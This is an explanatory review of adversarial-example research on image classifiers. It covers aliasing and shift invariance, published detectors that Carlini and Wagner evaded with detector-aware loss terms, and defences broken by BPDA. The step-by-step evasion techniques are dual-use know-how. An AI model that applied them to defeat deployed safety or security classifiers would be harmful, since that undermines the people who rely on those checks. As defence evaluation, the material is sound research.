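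Real networks also downsample, which means that some layers keep only every second row and column of a map to save computation. Suppose a map has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Keeping every second column leaves only black columns or, if the stripes move by one pixel, only white ones. This happens because samples determine a pattern only if all its frequencies are below half the sampling rate, a result from signal processing called the sampling theorem. Keeping every second column is therefore safe only for patterns that take more than four pixels to repeat, and the stripes repeat every two. Finer patterns appear in the samples as coarser ones that were not in the map, an effect called aliasing.

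Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's top label on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, as is usual in training, and then moved the square by one pixel. The top label changed for about 5–14% of the photographs, depending on the network. In another test, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels across, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. For some networks, the label then changed for close to 30% of the photographs, even though Azulay and Weiss had not searched for a harmful shift.

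One of their networks, InceptionResNetV2, downsamples by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so the theory guarantees an unchanged result for only one in 3,600 shifts. Training on randomly shifted pictures helps, but mostly for pictures that resemble the training photographs. The label almost never changed for these, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs. Newer networks still have the problem, according to *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024).

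### Three repairs

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before downsampling it, and Zhang (2019) built this into standard networks in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. Max-pooling, a common downsampling step, divides a map into blocks and keeps the largest value in each. With blocks of two, the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the row by one place gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's version takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, blurs the result with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and then keeps every second value. The two outputs are now 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average.

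Zhang measured *consistency*, how often a network gives two random shifts of a picture the same label. On ImageNet, a wider blur raised the consistency of ResNet-50 from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%.

The improvement is small partly because the layers after the blur can undo its effect. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright pixel. Blurring it with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or, after a one-pixel shift, 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so their averages are the same. But networks contain nonlinear steps that set low values to zero. With a cut-off of 5, the rows become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 6, 0, 0, and their averages differ. In the test with shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time in networks with Zhang's blur.

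In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) changed which pixels the network keeps. There are four ways to keep every second row and column, since the rows and the columns can each start from odd or even. A shift moves the pixels from one of these four grids to another. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid whose values have the largest sum of squares, so it keeps the same pixels after a shift. If pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter on the other (a circular shift), the network is 100% consistent even before training. On CIFAR-10, the method also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.0% to 94.0%. But a moving camera brings in new content at the edge, and in tests that imitated this, consistency was between 92.5% and 96.3%.

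A network can be consistent without being accurate. On upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures, Chaman and Dokmanić's network was still 100% consistent but only 44.8% accurate. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, 2022) mention the extreme case of a network that always outputs zeros, which is perfectly shift-invariant but useless.

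*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) extended the repair to vision transformers and to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, so even a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry replaced the cutting with a series of gentler downsampling steps, each with a filter that removes the frequencies that would cause aliasing. They also changed attention, the step in which each patch draws information from the others. Their version uses weights that are sums over all positions, and these sums stay the same when the whole picture shifts.

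They then let an attacker choose the worst of 169 circular shifts, either up to six pixels in each direction in whole-pixel steps or up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Small model | Accuracy without a shift | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel-grid shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

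The alias-free model took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary one. It did better than the other transformers when the shifts imitated real camera movement, though it has no exact guarantee for those shifts.

These repairs turn an understanding of the natural instability into a defence against an attacker who can only shift the image. If a network is exactly invariant to shifts, no shift changes its output, however much the attacker knows. Testers can also measure worst-case accuracy exactly on a small grid by trying every shift, whereas PGD gives only an upper bound on it.

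The guarantee does not extend to small changes in pixel values, which Michaeli and Soudry did not test. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that a small shift can change pixel values a lot. Where a black area meets a white one, moving the picture by one pixel changes some values by all 255 levels, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight. A network can therefore be safe against every shift and still have an adversarial example within the budget around every picture. Exact invariance even makes such an example more reliable for the attacker, because the network gives all circular shifts of a picture the same label, so an altered picture that fools the network still does so after any of those shifts.

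### A white dot and a black dot

Shift invariance can also make small pixel changes more effective as attacks. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two classes that each contain one picture, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey in the same place. Grey pixels have the value 0, white 1 and black −1, and d is the number of pixels. The *margin* is the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between the classes.

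Without shift invariance, the margin is the distance between the two pictures, which is 2. The best boundary lies halfway, so an attacker has to move a picture by a distance of 1 to reach it. The shortest way is to erase the dot, which leaves a plain grey picture that a person could not classify either.

Now suppose a linear classifier must give every circular shift of a picture the same label. It computes a weighted sum w·x and compares it with a threshold T, where the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

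1. Suppose picture x belongs to the class below the threshold. Then w·x must be below T for all d shifts of x, and so must the average of these d results.
2. Over all the shifts, each pixel value visits each position once. The average of the shifted pictures is therefore a flat picture in which every pixel has the mean brightness m of x, and the average result is m times the sum of the weights.
3. For a picture in the other class, the same average must be above T. Two pictures with the same mean brightness have the same average result, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them.
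4. If the mean brightnesses differ by Δ, the gap between the classes is at most Δ times the sum of the weights. That sum is at most √d, which it reaches when all the weights are equal. The margin is therefore √d · Δ.

Such a classifier can only use average brightness. The white dot has mean brightness 1/d and the black dot −1/d, so the margin is √d · 2/d = 2/√d. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the margin falls from 2 to about 0.07. The attacker has to cover half of this, about 0.036, and can do so by darkening every pixel by 1/784, about a sixth of one level on the 256-level scale. If pixels can only take whole levels, darkening 128 of them by one level each is enough. The white dot remains plainly visible, but the classifier labels the picture "black dot".

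Singla and colleagues prove that, in this example, certain two-layer neural networks of unlimited width behave as if they were linear. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, puts its boundary halfway between the dots, while a shift-invariant convolutional network separates pictures by total brightness. Trained networks of finite width behaved similarly. Flipping the fully connected network's answer took a change to the picture of about 1, compared with about 1/√d for the convolutional network.

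A different invariant classifier would be much safer. Suppose it adds the brightest and darkest pixel values and labels the picture "white dot" if the sum is positive. Shifts do not change the sum. To fool this classifier, an attacker can dim the white dot to 0.5 and darken some other pixel to −0.5, a change of about 0.71 for a picture of any size. The weakness in the example therefore comes from combining invariance with a linear boundary. Ordinary training does not favor the safer rule, since both rules label the two training pictures and all their shifts correctly.

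### From dots to photographs

Singla and colleagues ran their most controlled experiment with real data on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained networks with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the pictures. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Padding extends each edge of the picture with pixels from the opposite side, which lets the filter take more positions. The amount of padding therefore controls the degree of shift invariance, while the number and size of the filters stay fixed.

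| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.1% | 15.1% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

Under PGD attacks, the more consistent networks were less robust. Because the networks differ in little else, this is good evidence that the invariance itself lowers robustness in this setting. But the evidence comes from one-layer networks on simple images, and these networks are far less consistent than a typical modern network.

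For larger networks, Singla and colleagues compared existing designs. On CIFAR-10, several ResNets had a consistency above 75%, compared with 34.8% for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and 29.2% for a network without convolution. The ResNets were more accurate on clean pictures, but their accuracy fell faster as the attack grew stronger. Among convolutional networks on ImageNet, AlexNet had the lowest consistency and unusually high robustness. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 83.5% and 78.1%, resisted attacks much better than two ResNets with 87.2% and 88.3%.

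These architecture comparisons are correlational. AlexNet, ResNets and transformers differ in depth, layers and accuracy, and any of these differences could affect robustness. Singla and colleagues considered whether batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, could explain the results instead. AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalization, which is evidence against it being the whole explanation but doesn't rule out the other differences. The transformers and ResNets also differ little in consistency compared with their other differences.

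Their synthetic data show that invariance can have the opposite effect. They made two datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. One contained random, mutually perpendicular signals. The other contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average distance an attacker had to move a signal.

| Signals per class | Random: fully connected | Random: shift-invariant | Waves: fully connected | Waves: shift-invariant |
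|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Invariance made the network easier to attack on random signals and two to three times harder to attack on waves. The shifts of a random signal spread over all 2,000 dimensions, so the network has to give the same label to points in many new directions. A shifted sine wave is only a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which are already in its class. The waves also show that the linear theorem does not describe every invariant network. The waves all average zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the two classes.

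Singla and colleagues suspected that the extra dimensions matter because they shrink the margin. To separate the two effects, they widened the margin by giving all the signals in a class a shared component, and trained only fully connected networks. With a strong shared component, the attack distance was 0.181 for 50 signals per class and 0.170 for 200, so the number of dimensions hardly mattered. They consider this explanation tentative. If it is right, the effect of a shift repair on security depends on whether the shifted copies of one class come close to another class. Someone who knows why downsampling causes instability would still have to examine the data to find that out.

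### When less aliasing helps

Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling makes a system shift invariant by keeping the same pixels after a shift, but without a blur it doesn't remove aliasing. That matters if attackers exploit aliasing, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) propose in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*. They built a toy system that keeps only every second row and column of an image and then looks for edges. An attacker who knows this can put the harmful pattern on the pixels that are kept and use the discarded ones to disguise it. With changes of at most 16/255, the image looks the same to a person, but the system's output is completely different.

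Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba then reduced aliasing throughout ordinary networks. They added blurs and changed the nonlinear step so that it leaves at least 60% of the values in each feature map intact, apart from a shared constant. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. In the last column, the attack budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each value, and is the largest such budget they tried.

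| Network | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Straight-line budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Less aliasing | 87.4% | 61.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 42.1% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial training, less aliasing | 83.0% | 74.2% | 39.5% | 38.3% |

At the smallest attack budget, reducing aliasing raised accuracy by 50 percentage points without adversarial training. This is the best evidence here that knowledge of a natural instability can make attacks harder. But at the usual budget of 8/255, the same network's accuracy was only 5.7%. Combining reduced aliasing with adversarial training greatly improved robustness to attacks limited by Euclidean distance, which the training had not covered, but slightly reduced robustness to the kind it had covered.

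The figures may be too high, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested only with PGD and a one-step version of it. They did not use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers have treated as a standard test since 2020. They argue that PGD is enough because their network is fully differentiable and trains normally, which they take to rule out misleading gradients. But a network can train normally and still have misleading gradients. In "catastrophic overfitting", a known failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks, the network learns to resist the single step but loses its resistance to attacks that take several.

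Removing aliasing seems to help with that failure too. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) replaced ordinary downsampling with an aliasing-free version and found that it prevented catastrophic overfitting, while other recent improvements to downsampling did not. One-step training takes much less computation than training with full PGD, and they report that their method is around five times faster than earlier defences. The network still learns its resistance from attacks during training, and the better downsampling keeps one-step training from failing.

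## Ten detectors that looked for unnatural images (2017)

A system that cannot label an attacked picture correctly might still be able to reject it. In 2016 and 2017 several research groups built detectors that measure how attacked images differ from natural ones and reject any picture that looks unnatural. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that natural images probably occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. An adversarial change does not alter what the picture shows, so they expected it to push the picture off that surface, where a suitable measurement could detect it.

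In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to test ten detectors from seven papers. None withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

### What the detectors measured

Three of the ten detectors used a second network or its equivalent. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for attacked images, so a digit classifier had eleven labels instead of ten. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to classify images as natural or attacked. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a network of this kind to the classifier's inner layers.

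Other detectors used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of pictures varies and ranks them from most to least variation. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that attacked pictures varied much more than natural ones in the lowest-ranked directions. On MNIST, this measurement separated attacked from clean pictures perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen picture from a many-step attack scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 92.8% of the time.

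Two detectors compared distributions. Grosse and colleagues used a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which computes a difference between two sets of pictures, shuffles the pictures between the sets and computes it again. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the sets probably have different sources. Feinman and colleagues judged single pictures by kernel density. Let φ(x) be the output of the classifier's last hidden layer for picture x. The detector compares x with the training pictures s that have the label the network gave x, and computes

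K(x) = average over s of exp( −|φ(x) − φ(s)|² / b² ),

where b sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. A low K means that the picture does not resemble others with its label.

Feinman and colleagues' other detector measured instability directly. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. They left it on after training, ran each picture through the network many times and measured how much the outputs varied. If F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run, the score is

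U(x) = average of |F(x)|² − |average of F(x)|².

U is zero when all runs agree. The detector rejects pictures with a high U, on the theory that random changes to the network will alter its answer for an attacked picture but not for a natural one.

### Attackers who know nothing, everything or something

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. With Z for the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities, the attack minimizes

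|x′ − x|² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( highest other score − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The term ℓ falls as the target's score overtakes the others, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it succeed, and the attack finds c by trial. PGD searches within a fixed limit on the size of the change, whereas this attack finds how large a change it needs, so the effect of a defence can be measured by how much it increases the average distance.

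They considered three attackers. The first attacks only the classifier, unaware that a detector exists. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows the detector's type and training method, but has to build a substitute from other data.

The table gives results for the unaware and fully aware attackers. Distances are averages, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Detector | Unaware, MNIST | Unaware, CIFAR-10 | Fully aware, MNIST | Fully aware, CIFAR-10 |
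|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | distance 2.05 | distance about 0.2 |
| Extra class | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms | 2.26 | less than 5% further |
| Network on inner layers | – | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | – | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Principal components | caught | no detectable difference | evaded | no evasion needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | missed sets of 100 | missed sets of 10,000 | no evasion needed | no evasion needed |
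| Kernel density | caught | ineffective | 3.81 | no evasion needed |
| Dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught | 3.68 | 1.1 |

Several detectors failed on CIFAR-10 before anyone tried to evade them. The kernel density detector rated the attacked picture as more natural than the original 80% of the time. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of pictures from simple attacks, but a stronger attack reduced that to the rate in the table, even though the attacker still didn't know about the detector.

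Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. To attack the extra-class defence, the attacker trained a substitute network on half the data and attacked it instead. The resulting images fooled the defender's network 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had the defence. The detector therefore added only 4% to the distance, and most of the extra distance came from attacking an unseen network.

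### The detector's score becomes part of the loss

A fully aware attacker treats evasion as one more thing to optimize. Against Gong and colleagues' separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined classifier and detector into a single classifier with an extra class. Let D be the detector's score, positive for "attacked" and negative for "natural". The extra class gets the score

(D + 1) × the highest ordinary class score.

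Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If D is 0.3, the extra class scores 13 and wins, so the combined classifier rejects the picture. If D is −0.3, the extra class scores 7 and the ordinary label stands. So if the combined classifier gives a picture the target label, the picture has fooled both networks. The original attack succeeded every time against the combined classifier, at an average distance of 2.31 on MNIST.

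For kernel density, they added the term

max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 ),

where m is the median of −log K over the training pictures. The term reaches zero once the attacked picture looks at least as natural as half of the training set. Carlini and Wagner first found an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until the detector accepted it. They needed only 100 randomly chosen training pictures to estimate K during the search.

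The form of the added term affects whether an attack succeeds. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to evade their own detector by adding terms that kept the variance of the low-ranked components close to its natural value. Their search found no adversarial digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so they concluded that evasion seemed difficult. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector by allowing changes only along the high-ranked components, which left its measurement unchanged and showed that the earlier attempts had failed because of how they searched.

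Carlini and Wagner had the same trouble with dropout at first. When they put U into a combined classifier, the detector still caught 60% of the attacked pictures. U depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single c balanced the terms. They then removed U from the loss, sampled many versions of the network with different units switched off in each, and minimized the sum of ℓ over all of them. If every version confidently gives the target label, their outputs agree and U is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

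*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains a more general weakness of adding the two losses, which is that the search can use its budget making a picture look extremely natural to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. The paper's attack targets the classifier until the classifier gives the target label, then targets the detector, switching back if the label is lost. It also removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. The attack reduced the accuracy of four newer defended classifiers to 0%, while their detectors did worse than random guessing. One of these defences had a reported attack success rate of 2%. With the same budget and a 5% false alarm rate, the new attack succeeded every time.

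Detector designers now commonly run such tests themselves. *USAD* (2026) describes an attack that maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, a fixed sum that can waste the attack's budget. *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses several detector-aware attacks, including one that refines AutoAttack's results against the detector. It recommends attacking every detector directly.

### What dropout cost the attacker

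Carlini and Wagner call dropout the most effective of the ten defences. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average distance about fivefold, to 1.1. If spread evenly, that distance would change each of a picture's 3,072 values by about five levels on the 256-level scale. The changes remained imperceptible. On MNIST the distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what people can notice. They call this the largest distortion that any of the defences required, but their figure for kernel density on MNIST is slightly higher, at 3.81. Dropout therefore required the largest distortion only on CIFAR-10, where kernel density did not work at all.

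A plausible reason that getting past dropout took larger changes is that a picture must fool many versions of the network at once, which is nearly as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. An attacker who had already made those larger changes lost little by not knowing the parameters. On MNIST, 90% of the pictures built against one dropout network also fooled another, and increasing the distance by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%.

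### Why a true difference gave no protection

The principal components detector shows most clearly what went wrong. MNIST digits are centered, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The lowest-ranked components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks change border pixels slightly because nothing in their loss discourages it. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured a real difference, but an attacker can avoid it by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them when Carlini and Wagner used their own attack.

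An attack algorithm returns one of the many pictures that would fool the network. A detector trained on its results learns what those pictures have in common, which may include features specific to that algorithm. To stop an adaptive attacker, the detector would have to reject every adversarial picture within the budget, including those no existing algorithm would return. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports the same criticism of a later detector based on the response to noise.

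Improving the statistics does not remove this difficulty. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the distribution test had failed partly because it compared pictures poorly. Their version compares features from inside a trained classifier and detects sets of pictures made with six standard attacks. When they optimized an attack against the test and the classifier together, only 61% of the pictures still fooled the classifier, and the test still detected the set. This is better evidence than a static attack would give, but the attack targeted a version of the test with fixed settings, while the actual test is retuned on some of the pictures it receives. The test also judges whole sets, so it cannot identify which picture to reject.

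Carlini and Wagner's results do not prove that every detector must fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt detectors. If a detector labels a clean picture x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within distance ε of x, then it can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels every picture within ε/2 of x without rejecting any.

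1. Take an altered picture x′ within ε/2 of x. If the detector gives it a label, use that label, which must be correct.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search within ε/2 of x′ for any picture that it accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is that close.
3. Whatever picture the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector accepted it, so its label is correct.

The search is usually far too slow to be a practical defence, but it lets researchers compare claims about detectors with what is known about classifiers. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. An inefficient classifier that robust could exist,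 but none of the 12 papers claimed such a breakthrough.

### Persistence, a later observation of the same kind

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues measured how well a picture's label survives random noise in *Persistent Classification* (2024). They define a picture's 0.7-persistence as the largest σ for which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the label at every noise level below σ. If the decision boundary is flat, the half-space relation puts 0.7-persistence at about 1.9 times the picture's distance from the boundary. An attack that stops just across the boundary would therefore produce a picture with low persistence. Bell and colleagues argue that the boundary's curvature also contributes to low persistence, with adversarial examples lying in narrow, cone-like regions.

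In most networks, persistence was much lower for attacked pictures than for natural ones. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, it averaged 0.0146 for natural pictures of goldfinches and 0.0011 for attacked ones. For the largest convolutional network on MNIST, the averages were 0.79 and 0.09. But in three very simple digit networks, the attacked pictures were more stable. In the network with the strongest penalty on large weights, persistence averaged 1.92 for natural digits and 12.22 for attacked ones, because the attack had to change the digits so much that they ended up deep inside the wrong class. Even standard attacks therefore do not always produce adversarial examples with low persistence.

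Bell and colleagues did not build a detector, and they warn that one based on their measurements might be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A fair test would first set the persistence threshold so that the detector rejects only a small share of natural pictures, such as 1%. The attacker would then search for pictures that get the wrong label but have persistence above the threshold. The share of noisy copies that keep a label changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the attacker would minimize the average loss towards the wrong label over many noisy copies, at the noise levels the detector uses. The testers would need to check the results with fresh noise and report both how many attacks succeeded and how far the pictures had moved.

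Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, had already run a similar attack on randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier can issue a certified radius, a distance within which its label provably stays the same, and the radius grows with the share of noisy copies that agree. The attack averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies and allowed large but smooth changes that are hard to see. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled pictures looked more stable than natural ones at all four noise levels tested, with an average radius of 0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, where the attack tried only ten target classes, they looked slightly more stable at the lowest noise level (0.31 compared with 0.30), but less stable at σ = 0.5 (0.38 compared with 0.61). An attacker can therefore make mislabelled pictures stable under noise, at least on CIFAR-10 with large changes. This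 could be harder against an ordinary network when only small changes are allowed.

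## Nine defences from one conference and their hidden gradients (2018)

Many defences change how a model computes a label from a picture, and against some of them PGD stops finding adversarial examples. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 13 papers on defences in 2018, and nine of these claimed security against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

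The general term for this effect is *gradient masking*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call it *obfuscated gradients* when it results from the design of the defence rather than from something the network happened to learn in training.

| Defence | What it does | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | shattered | 0% |
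| Input transformations | compress, round or rebuild the picture | shattered, partly random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags pictures at unusual distances from their neighbours | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units of the network | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the picture's size and position at random | stochastic | 0% |
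| PixelDefend | replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the picture with the closest one a generator can make | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD attacks | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on attacked pictures and keeps their scores close to the clean ones | none | 16% |

Most of these figures are for the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value. The attacks did not refute the claims made for the two defences without obfuscated gradients, but the claim for cascade adversarial training is much weaker. Its accuracy is 16% at about half the usual budget, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues achieves over 70% at that budget.

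### How a defence loses its gradient

A *shattered* gradient does not exist, is zero or points the wrong way, usually because some step of the computation is discontinuous. These defences are meant to get their security from such a step, which the designer puts in front of the network. Its output jumps abruptly at some points and is flat between them, so a small change to the picture appears to have no effect, and the gradient gives the attacker no direction to move in. But pictures that fool the network still exist within the budget.

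A *stochastic* gradient comes from a defence that makes random choices each time it labels a picture. The attacker computes the gradient for one set of choices, but the defence then makes different ones, so a change that worked in the attacker's copy may fail in the real system.

Gradients *vanish or explode* when a defence passes a picture through a long chain of computations, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step gives a product of about 0.00003, and a factor of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000. Either result may be useless for choosing a direction.

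### A pixel rounded to eight levels

Rounding is the simplest way to shatter a gradient. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested a defence that stores each pixel value in three bits, which leaves eight levels. For a value v between 0 and 1, the defence can compute g(v) by rounding 7v to the nearest whole number and dividing by 7. Suppose the attacker's loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in g(v).

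1. A pixel with v = 0.48 has 7v = 3.36, which rounds to 3, so g(v) = 3/7, or about 0.429. The result is the same for every v between about 0.357 and 0.5.
2. The derivative of g at 0.48 is therefore 0. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to v is 2 × 0 = 0, and PGD leaves the pixel where it is.
3. The attacker now pretends that g(v) = v, which has derivative 1. The estimate becomes 2 × 1 = 2, so the attacker raises v by a step of 2/255.
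4. After three such steps, v is about 0.504, which rounds to 4/7, or about 0.571. The attacker has moved the pixel by six levels on the 256-level scale, and the network's input has jumped by about 36.

With a budget of 8/255, many pixels cannot reach the next jump. There are seven jumps, and a value can cross one in the helpful direction only if it starts within eight levels of it. If the values are spread evenly, about 22% of them (7 × 8/255) can do so. Each of these moves the network's input by 255/7 levels, so the average change over all pixels is eight levels, the same as without rounding. The false derivative of 1 is therefore right on average, even though it is wrong for every individual pixel, and the average matters because a network adds up the effects of thousands of pixels.

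### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner generalised this trick as *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation*, or BPDA. It works as follows.

1. The attacker runs the current picture through the real defended network, including every jump, and computes the loss. This is the forward pass.
2. Backpropagation then works from the loss back towards the pixels. When it reaches a step without a useful derivative, the attacker uses the derivative of a smooth function that approximates the step.
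3. The attacker changes the picture in the direction of the resulting gradient, returns it to the budget and repeats.

If a preprocessor g returns nearly the picture it received, the attacker can use the identity as the smooth function. The attacker then computes the gradient of the undefended network f at g(x) and applies it to x. A defender who puts a preprocessor in front of an existing classifier can hardly prevent this approximation, because a preprocessor that changed ordinary pictures a lot would ruin the classifier's accuracy on them.

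The smooth function belongs only in the backward pass, where the attacker uses it to choose the next step. The forward pass has to run the real defence, including its jumps, so that the attacker can tell whether a picture succeeds. When the attackers used the smooth function in both passes, the attack did nothing against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

Thermometer encoding was based on Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that adversarial examples arise because networks respond almost linearly to their input. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) tried to break this linearity by turning each pixel value into a binary code. With ten levels, entry k of the code is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave its code unchanged and occasionally flip one entry. Ordinary PGD cannot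 search over such codes, so the researchers adapted it and trained networks on the resulting attacks. They reported that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

For the backward pass, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced entry k of the code with v − k/10, limited to between 0 and 1. A value of 0.66 then gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up gives back the code. The paper describes rounding down, which would give only zeros, but this doesn't affect the attack because it depends on the slopes. The slope is 1 in the first six entries, so the gradient can pass through them to the pixel.

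At the usual budget, a network with the encoding but without adversarial training had 50% accuracy under the designers' attack and 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training, the figures were 80% and 30%. The 30% is well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding made the defence worse because it kept stronger attacks out of the training process, so the network trained against the designers' weaker attack and did not learn to resist a stronger one.

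### Rebuilding the picture

Guo and colleagues tried five transformations on ImageNet photographs: cropping and rescaling, rounding to three bits, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and quilting. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest picture consistent with them. Quilting rebuilds the picture using 5 × 5 patches from a collection of a million taken from clean photographs, so that ideally the result contains no pixel the attacker changed.

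"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" favoured total variation minimisation and image quilting because both are random and hard to differentiate, and argued that a strong transformation defence should have both properties. It criticised adversarial training for producing a differentiable network, which is open to standard attacks. In its tests, however, the attacker knew the network's parameters but not that the system altered its input, so the attacks did not account for the transformation. Under these conditions, a network trained on pictures rebuilt by total variation minimisation kept between 31% and 48% accuracy under four attacks, compared with 66% on clean pictures. The paper left attacks designed for its defences to future work.

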